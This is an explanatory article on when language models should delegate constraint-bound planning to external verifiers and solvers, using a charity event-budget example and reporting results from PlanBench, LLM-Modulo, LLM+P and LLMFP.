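# When language models should hand constraint-bound planning to external solvers and verifiers

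## Hard constraints, and the difference between checking a plan and finding one

Automated planning is the branch of computer science that studies how to choose actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Specialized programs have done this for decades, but they need the problem in a formal notation. People now also bring planning problems, such as scheduling a week of café shifts or a tour of six cities, to large language models like GPT-5 or Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Many of these problems contain a hard constraint, a condition the plan must meet, such as a budget cap or the capacity of a van. Violating a hard constraint makes a plan invalid, however good the rest of it is, while ignoring a soft constraint, or preference, makes the plan worse but still usable.

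A model can answer such a request by unaided planning, producing the plan from its own reasoning. It can also delegate the checking or the search to an outside program. A verifier is a program that checks whether a given plan meets the stated constraints, and a solver is one that searches for a plan that meets them or shows that none exists. To delegate, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a program and supplies its inputs. The software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.

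Whether delegation is worth the trouble depends a good deal on how much harder it is to find a plan than to check one.

### The charity example

Suppose a charity has 1,000 pounds and 10 volunteer hours to spend on events. It can run each of five events at most once, and it wants as many attendees as possible.

| Event | Cost (pounds) | Volunteer hours | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 5 | 60 |
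| B | 300 | 3 | 40 |
| C | 500 | 4 | 65 |
| D | 200 | 2 | 25 |
| E | 350 | 4 | 45 |

A and C draw the biggest crowds and D is cheap, but the three together break both limits. They would bring 150 people, cost 1,100 pounds and take 11 hours.

A more careful planner might rank the events by attendees per pound, which gives the order A, B, C, E, D. Taking A and then B uses 700 pounds and 8 hours. C and E no longer fit, but D does, so the plan becomes A+B+D, with 900 pounds, 10 hours and 125 attendees. This plan is valid, but the best plan is B+C+D, which costs exactly 1,000 pounds, takes 9 hours and brings 130 attendees. It leaves out A, the event with the best ratio, because A uses half the volunteer hours.

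A+B+D is a good answer if the charity wants any valid plan, but it is wrong if the charity wants the best one. Planning researchers call the first task satisficing and the second optimal. Here, 19 of the 32 possible combinations are within both limits, if doing nothing counts as one.

Now the trustees ask for at least 135 attendees. C+D+E draws exactly 135 people and takes exactly 10 hours, but it costs 1,050 pounds, which is over budget. Checking any single plan takes three sums, for pounds, hours and attendees. Rejecting C+D+E leaves 31 other combinations, and the charity can't be sure that no plan works until a search has covered all 32. The search can rule out some of them in batches. Sets of two or fewer events draw at most 125 people, and sets of four or more cost at least 1,250 pounds. That leaves the ten sets of three. Six of them reach 135 attendees, but the cheapest of those six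 costs 1,050 pounds, so the request is infeasible, meaning that no plan meets all its constraints.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, and a planner is sound if it never returns one. A planner is complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists.

With a final check on attendance, the attendees-per-pound method is sound but not complete. It adds an event only if the event still fits, so it never exceeds the budget or the hours. But if the plan needs at least 130 attendees, the method reaches only 125 and returns no plan, although B+C+D would meet the requirements. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejected every plan would be sound.

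Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. They ran every plan through a sound checker and discarded the failures, which addresses soundness but does nothing for completeness. In LLM-Modulo, a model proposes plans and external verifiers judge them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Position* that the completeness of this design depends on whether the model ever proposes the right candidate. The trustees' request has no right candidate, and a verifier could reject any number of proposals without establishing that the next one must fail too.

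### How the work grows

Write $x_A = 1$ if the charity runs event A and $x_A = 0$ if it does not, and do the same for the others. The trustees' request is then three inequalities:

$$400x_A + 300x_B + 500x_C + 200x_D + 350x_E \le 1000$$

$$5x_A + 3x_B + 4x_C + 2x_D + 4x_E \le 10$$

$$60x_A + 40x_B + 65x_C + 25x_D + 45x_E \ge 135$$

With $n$ events, checking a plan still takes three sums of at most $n$ terms each. The number of combinations is $2^n$, which is about a million for 20 events and more than $10^{15}$ for 50.

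Complexity theory makes this contrast precise by sorting yes/no questions into classes. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) explains that NP is the class in which a "yes" has a witness, typically the solution itself, that a computer can verify in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Every other problem in NP translates quickly into each of them, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most researchers expect that none exists. A request for the best plan becomes a yes/no question once it has a target, such as "is there a plan with at least 135 attendees?" Attendance in the example always comes in multiples of five,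 so proving that no plan reaches 135 also proves that B+C+D is the best plan.

The charity's problem belongs to this hard family. Brucker, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan (1975), in *Complexity of Machine Scheduling Problems*, define knapsack, a classic NP-complete problem, as deciding whether any subset of some given whole numbers adds up to exactly $b$. Any knapsack problem can be written as a charity problem in which each number becomes an event that costs that many pounds and draws that many people, and volunteer hours are unlimited. A plan that costs at most $b$ pounds and draws at least $b$ people must then cost exactly $b$ pounds, so a fast method for all charity problems would also solve knapsack quickly.

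Brucker and colleagues used arguments of this sort to show that a large number of scheduling problems are NP-complete, and that a small change can turn an easy problem into one of these. Suppose a workshop has two machines and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. If each job has at most two operations, a fast method exists, but if jobs can have three, the problem is NP-complete. They remark that the step from two to three often has this effect "for some mystical reason". Resource limits can have the same effect. Equal-length, independent jobs on three identical machines are trivial to schedule, since the machines can take them three at a time. *Scheduling Subject to Resource Constraints* (Blazewicz, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan, 1980) reports that the problem becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) when the jobs need different amounts of one scarce shared resource.

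Classical planning, where the answer is a sequence of actions, is harder still. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a bare version in which a state is a list of true-or-false conditions and each action has preconditions and effects. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has only two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation takes. Bylander shows that planning is in PSPACE with a recursive search. To check whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, the search tries every possible state as the midpoint and checks each half in the same way. The recursion is only about $\log N$ levels deep, so the computer never has to store many states at once, but the running time can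 be enormous.

The difficulty arises because plans can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs can be described in a few lines, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Checking a plan is usually fast because each step is quick to check, but a plan with exponentially many steps still takes a long time. Bäckström and Jonsson note that planning drops to NP-complete if only plans of polynomial length are allowed and single steps are quick to check.

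In block stacking, too, a valid plan is easier to find than the shortest one. Putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up always works, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, according to earlier work that Bylander cites.

### Worst cases and everyday requests

A complexity class describes how the work grows across all possible inputs, including the hardest ones, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of any particular request. The charity's problem belongs to an NP-hard family, but a treasurer could solve it by hand in ten minutes.

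Larger practical problems are often manageable too. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can take values that make every clause in a list true. It was the first problem proved NP-complete. Yet *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reports that engineers used SAT solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor, even though modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas. Industrial formulas have a lot of structure that solvers exploit. Planning is similar, since Bäckström and Jonsson describe most of its benchmark problems as NP-complete or easier.

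A problem that is hard for a solver is not necessarily hard for a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues made the strongest version of this claim, arguing that if a model approximately retrieves plans from its training data, the complexity of the task should not affect its performance at all. The results of later experiments are less clear-cut.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave five models random SAT problems with up to ten variables, some of them phrased as choosing dishes for a group of picky eaters. Accuracy was high when there were few constraints or very many, and fell to roughly 10 percent in between, where solvers also slow down. DeepSeek R1 did much better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. These results suggest that the problems that are hard for solvers are also hard for models. But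 Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5, and did not find the solver's easy-hard-easy pattern. Their models did worse on larger problems, particularly those with more than 25 variables.

In random formulas, the number of constraints per variable and the effort a solver needs change together, so a change in a model's accuracy could be due to either. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separates the two using pairs of formulas that have nearly the same number of constraints per variable but require very different amounts of solver work, up to 51 times as much at the largest size. If what is hard for solvers were also hard for models, models should do better on the formulas that are easier for the solver. Llama 3.3 did better on them by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 Maverick did worse by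 32. In a separate test, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, reduced Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100 percent to about 7 percent.

Verma's result warrants caution because the models saw smaller formulas, where the difference in solver effort is more modest, and only had to answer yes or no. Newer models also outperform all those in the three studies. Still, NP-completeness seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model will get a particular request right. The number of items and the wording of the request seem at least as important.

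### Planning languages, solvers and what a model can delegate

A solver takes a formal problem as input, so a person or a model first has to translate the trustees' email into one. This step is called formalization.

Classical planning problems are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998 and developed around the International Planning Competition. Corrêa and colleagues illustrate it with a delivery firm. A *domain file* defines the kinds of objects, the relations between them and the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities. A *task file* describes a particular case, in which a truck and a package are in Paris and the package should end up in London. The plan is to load the package, drive and unload it. Full PDDL is so expressive that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that even the memory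 needed can grow exponentially, according to *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011). Checking a plan is still mechanical, and VAL, the checker that Corrêa and colleagues used, does it by checking that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end.

The charity's request calls for a selection and some sums, not a sequence, so a constraint solver suits it better. In *Thinking big* (Scallan, 2026), the computer scientist Gene Freuder describes constraint problems in terms of variables, the values they can take, and constraints on which combinations of values are allowed. In theory, the algorithms can solve any problem in that form, though Freuder adds that it "might take the age of the universe". SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. A constraint solver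 or an SMT solver can take the three inequalities above almost as written and report that no solution exists.

That last answer, that no such plan exists, is harder to trust than a plan. Anyone can check B+C+D by adding up its cost, but a bare "no" includes nothing to check. SAT researchers dealt with this by having solvers write out a proof of each negative answer, which a separate program can check. These proofs can be huge. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) mentions one of about 200 terabytes, for a problem about Pythagorean triples.

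A model facing the charity's request can delegate in several ways. It can pick the events itself and have a verifier check the sums. It can pass the whole search to a solver and report the result, including that 135 attendees are impossible. Or it can run a planner that a model wrote beforehand. Corrêa and colleagues cite their own earlier work on this last approach, in which models wrote Python code to guide a classical planner's search. For the charity, a dozen lines of code that try every combination would be enough, and the treasurer could reuse them each month with new figures. A mistake in the code would also recur every month, so it would be wise to test it first on a case with a known answer, such as this one.

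## The view that every plan needs an outside check

Kambhampati and colleagues, planning researchers at Arizona State University, argue that language models can suggest plans but can't be relied on to get them right, so a sound verifier should check every plan. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses about the same computation for each, however hard the question. The group thinks this alone rules out principled reasoning. For example, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, and some cases need a very long search, but a model that answers directly takes no longer on hard cases than on easy ones.

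Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that models do "approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning or planning. Unlike a database, which returns the exact record it stored, a model rebuilds likely text word by word. It can therefore produce combinations nobody has written before, but it may also garble an answer that was in its training data.

Retrieval of this kind can supply much of what a plan needs. A planner has to know which actions exist, what they require and what they do, and then has to combine them so that they don't interfere with each other. Kambhampati thinks models are good at supplying the knowledge about actions, and that people mistake this for the ability to combine them. For example, a model's wedding plan might include a venue, a caterer and a band but have the caterer arrive before the hall opens, and a reader who never carries out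 the plan may not notice.

A correct plan doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Kambhampati compares this with the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have tested reasoning but now mostly identifies candidates who have practised such questions. His group therefore wanted problems that a model could not solve by recalling similar ones.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

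The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), contains about 26,250 prompts based on two domains from the International Planning Competition. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. The benchmark also includes copies of both domains with the names disguised. "Pick up" might become "attack" and "unstack" might become "feast", or random strings might replace the names. The prompt still explains what each action requires and does, so a classical planner faces the same problem. Drew McDermott introduced similar disguises at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners did not depend on particular domains.

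Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Without a worked example in the prompt, it solved 210 of them. It solved one when the problems were rewritten with misleading names and none when they were rewritten with random names. Adding a worked example raised those results to only 26 with misleading names and 12 with random names. Of 50 people who each tried one of the ordinary problems, 39 found a valid plan. GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600 even after extra training on a separate set of 1,000 solved problems.

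These results are good evidence that GPT-4's success depended on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it could not reason at all. The human participants saw only the ordinary version, and people might also struggle if "feast" meant lifting a block. The renamed problems were the one test that could clearly count against Kambhampati's thesis. It is hard to refute with ordinary test scores because he says that training on solved problems merely turns planning into retrieval, and one could say the same of almost any improvement.

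OpenAI trained its o1 models to write out long reasoning before answering, which lets them spend more computation on harder problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading names and 37.3 percent of those with random names. They described o1 as an approximate reasoner, in contrast to earlier models, which they called approximate retrievers. It was still unreliable on longer problems, solving only about 24 percent of 110 that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the original sets in about 0.12 seconds each.

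After o1, the case for outside checks rested on the lack of a guarantee that a plan is correct, and no longer on the claim that models merely retrieve. Even a model that is usually right gives the user no way to tell which of its plans are wrong. This argument doesn't depend on how models work, but it matters less in practice as errors become rarer. Corrêa and colleagues have since reported that frontier models rival leading planners, though *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes models' planning abilities as contested.

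### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo takes its name from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Its loop begins with a problem specification, and the user fills any gaps in the request. The software adds instructions, background data and a required format, and the model writes a candidate plan. If necessary, a model then converts the plan into a form that other programs can read.

Next, a bank of critics tests the plan. Hard critics, such as the plan checker VAL for PDDL problems, check the hard constraints. Soft critics assess style or the user's preferences. A language model can serve as a soft critic because the guarantee doesn't depend on it. A critic that finds a fault may just report that the plan failed, or it may name one fault, list them all or suggest a repair. A controller combines these reports into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when all the hard critics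 accept a plan or when it reaches the round limit, which was ten or fifteen in most of the group's experiments.

Suppose the charity needs at least 130 attendees. The loop might go like this:

| Round | Proposal | Pounds | Hours | Attendees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+C+D | 1,100 | 11 | 150 | Rejected: 100 pounds and 1 hour over |
| 2 | A+B+D | 900 | 10 | 125 | Rejected: 5 attendees short |
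| 3 | B+C+D | 1,000 | 9 | 130 | Accepted |

In the third round, a soft critic might flag that the plan leaves out A, which the volunteers enjoy most, but the loop could still return the plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of these rounds because someone who knows the right answer can unwittingly steer a model towards it, as people gave cues to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In their design, experts help build the critics once for each domain, and users clarify the request once for each problem.

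If the hard critics are sound, every plan that leaves the loop meets the limits they encode, however unreliable the model is, so the treasurer needs to trust three sums rather than the model. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything the critics leave out. If the budget critic omitted a 50-pound deposit for the hall, B+C+D would pass and the charity would overspend.

An accepted plan isn't necessarily the best one, either. Without the attendance target, the loop would have stopped at A+B+D. The loop is also incomplete, so ten rejections wouldn't prove to the trustees that 135 attendees are impossible. A controller that recorded every rejected set and required a new one each time could settle that after 32 proposals, but it would be doing a solver's job much more slowly.

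Kambhampati and colleagues concede that using a solver directly can be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can handle the problem. They still prefer critics because solvers limit what the user can express and critics are easier to combine. For example, one critic can add up costs while another runs a simulation. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where several people and programs each certify that they found no problem with a plan.

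### Who writes the critics?

The charity's critics take three lines of code, but in other domains the checker may be a large piece of software that someone has to write. The group argues that models can also help write it. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for travel plans, including one for the budget. The code typically needed only small fixes, such as syntax corrections, to work as well as the existing critics.

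That is encouraging, but the researchers had existing critics to compare the new ones with. A charity without existing critics would need another way to find mistakes in its new ones, and a faulty critic is worse than an obviously missing one because it approves bad plans.

More recently, *interwhen* (2026) automates this step with a system that generates verifiers from written policies and uses them to check a model's reasoning as it goes. The system raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B completed from 32 to 87 percent in the telecom part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The generated checks were clearly useful, though a higher completion rate doesn't establish that they were sound.

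A second objection is that some requirements have no formal test. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) gives the examples of tasks involving human emotion and ethics, and notes that even when a verifier exists, its formal language limits what it can check. The paper proposes letting a language model replace the verifier in such cases, which covers more tasks but gives up the verifier's guarantee. Kambhampati agrees that a sound verifier is unlikely for tasks like improving an essay, but adds that without one, it is easy to mistake a model for a competent critic because nothing exposes its errors.

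LLM-Modulo leaves such requirements to soft critics or to people. This works for preferences, but some hard constraints are also impossible to test with a program. For example, the trustees might reject any plan with an event that would embarrass the families the charity helps. The view is convincing for budgets, hours and capacities, but for a rule like this one, the outside check has to be a trustee who reads the plan.

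### How much the loop has helped

In the first test, in 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 retry 50 problems that it had failed in each of three domains. The verifier VAL checked its plans and reported the faults for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems, 35 of the Logistics problems and 5 of the Blocksworld problems with misleading names. It had solved about 34 percent of the full Blocksworld set on the first attempt, so the loop would bring the total to roughly 88 percent if those 50 failures were typical. The renamed problems show that a verifier can't help much when a model hardly ever proposes a valid plan.

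The same researchers gave GPT-4's drafts to LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan step by step. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from nothing. The draft did not help when the problem used misleading names.

Travel planning is closer to what people ask for. Each task in the TravelPlanner benchmark is to produce an itinerary that stays within a budget and follows rules about rooms, meals and transport. On 180 of these tasks, Gundawar and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4 to 20.6 percent with ten rounds of criticism. The budget critic was one of the three that flagged problems most often.

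Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the experiment with other models and added three scheduling tasks. The table shows the percentage of requests each model solved alone and with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
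| Trips through several cities | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every figure went up, but large problems stayed difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 of 200 ten-city trips alone and 15 with the loop.

The critics in these experiments were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the table shows what the loop can do when someone has already written the right tests. Even then, a critic may not cover the whole task. The goal of the friends task is to meet as many people as possible, but its only critic besides the format check looked for clashes in time and place, so a plan to meet too few people could pass.

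It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the criticism and how much from having more attempts. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini did worse when the feedback was only that the time didn't work, but identifying the first fault helped about as much as identifying all of them. Scores also rose when the program around the model did more of the search. Asking for several candidates in each round raised GPT-4o-mini's calendar score from 61.6 to 87.4 percent. On the travel task, GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1 to 36.1 percent when the software deleted accommodation that the critics had already ruled out.

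Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, made a more direct comparison, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. In the first setup, the model wrote a complete plan, a checker tested it, and after a failure the model started again with no feedback. In the second, the model tried one action at a time in a simulator and saw each result. It solved 65 problems in the first setup and 68 in the second, while Fast Downward solved 87. The difference of three between the setups could easily be chance, since each problem was run only once, and the second setup used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. In the second setup, the model also gave up on six problems as unsolvable, although it had solved four of them in the first.

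Stronger models seem to gain more from a verifier, at least on some tasks. In the 2024 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, the verifier loop raised o1-preview from 10 to 65 percent on travel planning and from about 24 to 98 percent on the long Blocksworld problems. On ten-city trips it reached only 15.5 percent after four rounds, when the researchers stopped because of the cost. The travel run cost about 432 dollars for 180 requests, compared with 68 dollars without the loop. But a cheaper model with a verifier can beat a more expensive model without one. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini reached 97 percent in up to 50 rounds for 2.48 dollars, while o1-mini alone scored 94 percent for 2.70 dollars. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the percentages and prices are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

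### Checking a plan before it is finished

The original loop tests only complete plans. Shao, You and colleagues, in *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* (2025), use the verifier during the search. The model proposes next steps, the verifier discards those that break the rules, and the system keeps the most promising partial plans. Promising plans are hard to identify because a budget problem may not show up until the end. In an earlier method, Tree of Thoughts, the model rates partial plans itself. Shao and colleagues instead learn the ratings from the verifier's results on practice problems, without changing the model.

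When a path ends in a final state $s_L$, the verifier gives it a score $f(s_L, p)$ for each requirement $p$. Every earlier state $s$ on the path then keeps the best score it has led to so far:

$$v(s \mid p) \leftarrow \max\big(v(s \mid p),\ f(s_L, p)\big)$$

A state's overall rating is its lowest score on any requirement, $\min_p v(s \mid p)$, because a plan that fails one requirement is invalid.

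These ratings can be too optimistic. Suppose the charity wants 130 attendees and the verifier tests all three limits only at the end. A partial plan containing just A gets full marks for attendance because A+C+D meets that limit, and full marks for money and hours because A+B+D meets those. Its overall rating is perfect, yet no plan that includes A meets all three limits.

The results were mixed. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o-mini solved 22 percent of the requests, compared with 11 percent when it rated its own partial plans. DeepSeek-V3 went from 8 to 72 percent on a task of choosing ten coloured blocks with the highest total score, though a short program that sorts the blocks would solve it perfectly. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 86 to 93 percent, but GPT-4o fell from 81 to 77. When the target was 30, GPT-4o fell from 67 to 56.

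In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) interrupt the model while it is still reasoning. They noticed that models sometimes find a valid plan but then give a wrong final answer. In Miconic, a domain about moving lift passengers, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had already reached a valid plan in 84 percent of the cases where its final answer was wrong.

The system pauses the model when it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", has it write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and sends that plan to VAL. If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it. If the plan is incomplete but breaks no rules, the model continues. If the plan breaks a rule, the system adds VAL's explanation to the model's reasoning, and after three consecutive identical violations it prompts the model to rethink its approach.

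Across five planning domains, the interruptions raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 82.8 to 93.2 percent. Checking only finished plans, with up to three rounds of feedback, did almost as well at 92.6 percent, and the two methods together reached 98.4 percent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, checking finished plans did better than interrupting, at 83.2 percent against 78.2 percent. The interruptions therefore work best when combined with a final check.

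Fast Downward solved every problem in these five domains, so planning there had no practical need for a language model. The better argument for the method comes from VirtualHome, a household-task simulator that has a plan checker but no ready-made planner. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded there 20 percent of the time on its own, 59 percent with interruptions and 69 percent with both kinds of check.

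## The view that models should translate and solvers should search

Fast Downward could solve every problem in those five domains because someone had already written them in PDDL. Users don't write their requests in PDDL, but a language model can translate them. This suggests that the model should turn the request into a formal problem, a solver should do the search, and the model should then explain the result in ordinary language.

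The main argument for this view is that a complete solver, given enough time, can return the best plan or show that no plan exists, which the LLM-Modulo loop can't do. But this guarantee covers only the formal problem, which may differ from the one the user had in mind.

### The charity's request as a formal problem

Here is the charity's request in MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems that many solvers can read:

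```
var 0..1: A;
var 0..1: B;
var 0..1: C;
var 0..1: D;
var 0..1: E;
constraint 400*A + 300*B + 500*C + 200*D + 350*E <= 1000;
constraint 5*A + 3*B + 4*C + 2*D + 4*E <= 10;
solve maximize 60*A + 40*B + 65*C + 25*D + 45*E;
```

The five yes-or-no variables and the two limits are the same as in the earlier inequalities, and the last line sets the objective of maximizing attendance. The solver returns B = C = D = 1 and A = E = 0, with 130 attendees, and marks the plan as optimal.

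The solver can establish this without trying all 32 combinations. Suppose it first splits the problem on whether A runs. If A runs, 600 pounds and 5 hours remain, and the best plans add either C alone or B and D together, for a total of 125 attendees. If A doesn't run, the other four events cost 1,350 pounds, which is over budget, so at least one must be dropped. Dropping only B or only D still leaves the plan over budget, dropping C leaves 110 attendees, and dropping E leaves 130. No smaller set without A draws more than 110. Solvers make many splits like this and skip any branch that can't beat the best plan so far.

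The trustees' demand for 135 attendees takes one more line:

```
constraint 60*A + 40*B + 65*C + 25*D + 45*E >= 135;
```

The solver now reports that the problem is unsatisfiable. Other changes are just as small. If the trustees insisted on running A or E, the model would replace that line with `constraint A + E >= 1;` and the solver would report a new best attendance of 125.

### Translating each request from scratch

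*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this design. It treats PDDL as a foreign language and planning requests as texts to translate. An expert writes the domain file once. For each request, GPT-4 reads one worked example and writes the task file, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

The group tested this on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, with 200 seconds of search per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

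| Domain | GPT-4 alone, any correct plan | LLM+P, any correct plan | LLM+P, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Grippers | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Storage | 25 | 85 | 85 |
| Barman | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 90 | 10 |
| Termes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Barman and Tyreworld, the search for the best plan usually ran out of time, while a faster search that didn't guarantee the best plan solved nearly every task. Most of the other failures came from task files that left something out. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left the tiles disconnected, so the planner found no solution. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain.

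Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a home robot that had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. Under GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, for a travel cost of 31. Under LLM+P's plan, it dealt with the can on the way to the pantry, which reduced the travel cost to 22.

PDDL suits sequences of actions, but planning a trip mostly means choosing flights, rooms and restaurants that fit together. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the model write constraints for Z3, an SMT solver. The model first turns the request into a list of instructions in English. For two cities in five days, the instructions put the first journey on the first day, the last on the last day, and the remaining one in between. The model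 then converts each instruction into Python code, which looks up flights and prices and passes the constraints to Z3.

On the 1,000 test requests in TravelPlanner, this design produced a valid itinerary 93.9 percent of the time with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2 percent with GPT-4 and 67.8 percent with Mistral Large. GPT-4 alone did so 4.4 percent of the time. In most failures, the system returned no plan, which is better than returning a wrong one. Even with Mistral Large, 97 percent of the plans it returned were valid.

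With GPT-4, a request cost about $0.74 and took four minutes, most of which the model spent writing code. The solver took 38 seconds on average, and only 1.3 percent of requests reached its 30-minute limit. o1-preview in the LLM-Modulo loop cost about $2.40 per request and solved 65 percent.

The comparison slightly favors the solver, because the prompt contained three hand-written examples that together covered TravelPlanner's rules. An expert had in effect done part of the formalization beforehand. However, the same prompts also worked on other tasks with a few extra lines of description. GPT-4o found the best plan in 18 of 25 warehouse-routing problems and in at least 23 of 25 problems in each of three other tasks.

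In *Planning Anything with Rigor*, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024) tried to remove the need for such examples. MIT's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* (2025) introduced their framework, LLMFP, to a wider audience with the case of a coffee company. The company buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and ships them to three shops, and it wants to meet a 23 percent rise in demand as cheaply as possible.

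LLMFP works in five steps:

1. The model states the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints. These include constraints that the user didn't mention, such as that a site can't roast more beans than it receives.
2. It lists every variable with its type, its source and the rules that apply to it.
3. It writes Python code for Z3.
4. The software runs the code, and the model puts the result into a standard format and comments on whether it makes sense.
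5. The model reviews the earlier steps, rewrites the first one that looks wrong and continues from there, up to five times.

The fourth step includes a sense check because a solver exploits any gap in the constraints. If the model omits the constraint that shipments can't be negative, the cheapest plan might include a negative shipment of coffee.

The researchers tested the framework on five allocation tasks, like the coffee problem, and four tasks that needed a sequence of actions. The table shows the average percentage of requests for which each method found the best plan.

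| Method | Allocation | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.7 | 32.0 |
| o1-preview alone | 29.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o writing Z3 code in one step | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing Z3 code in one step | 62.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with LLMFP | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with LLMFP | 80.7 | 91.8 |

Both models failed on almost every action sequence when they wrote the Z3 code in one step, so access to a solver was not enough. The list of variables was especially important. Without it, GPT-4o's score on action sequences fell from 87.5 to 0.1 percent.

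One of the group's experiments supports the division of labour particularly well, because it shows that search was the hard part for at least one model, o1-preview. When the group gave it the coffee problem in formal mathematical notation, leaving it nothing to translate, its success rate rose only from 25.9 to 34.2 percent.

The solver's advantage was much smaller when any valid plan counted as a success. By that standard, o1-preview solved 68.1 percent of the allocation requests and GPT-4o with LLMFP solved 86.4 percent. A solver therefore helps less than the table suggests when a user only needs a plan that stays within the limits.

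LLMFP cost about ten cents per request with GPT-4o. On the coffee problem it cost 14 cents, compared with 54 cents for o1-preview alone. It was faster than o1-preview on the allocation tasks (53 seconds versus 76) but slower on the action sequences (73 seconds versus 41).

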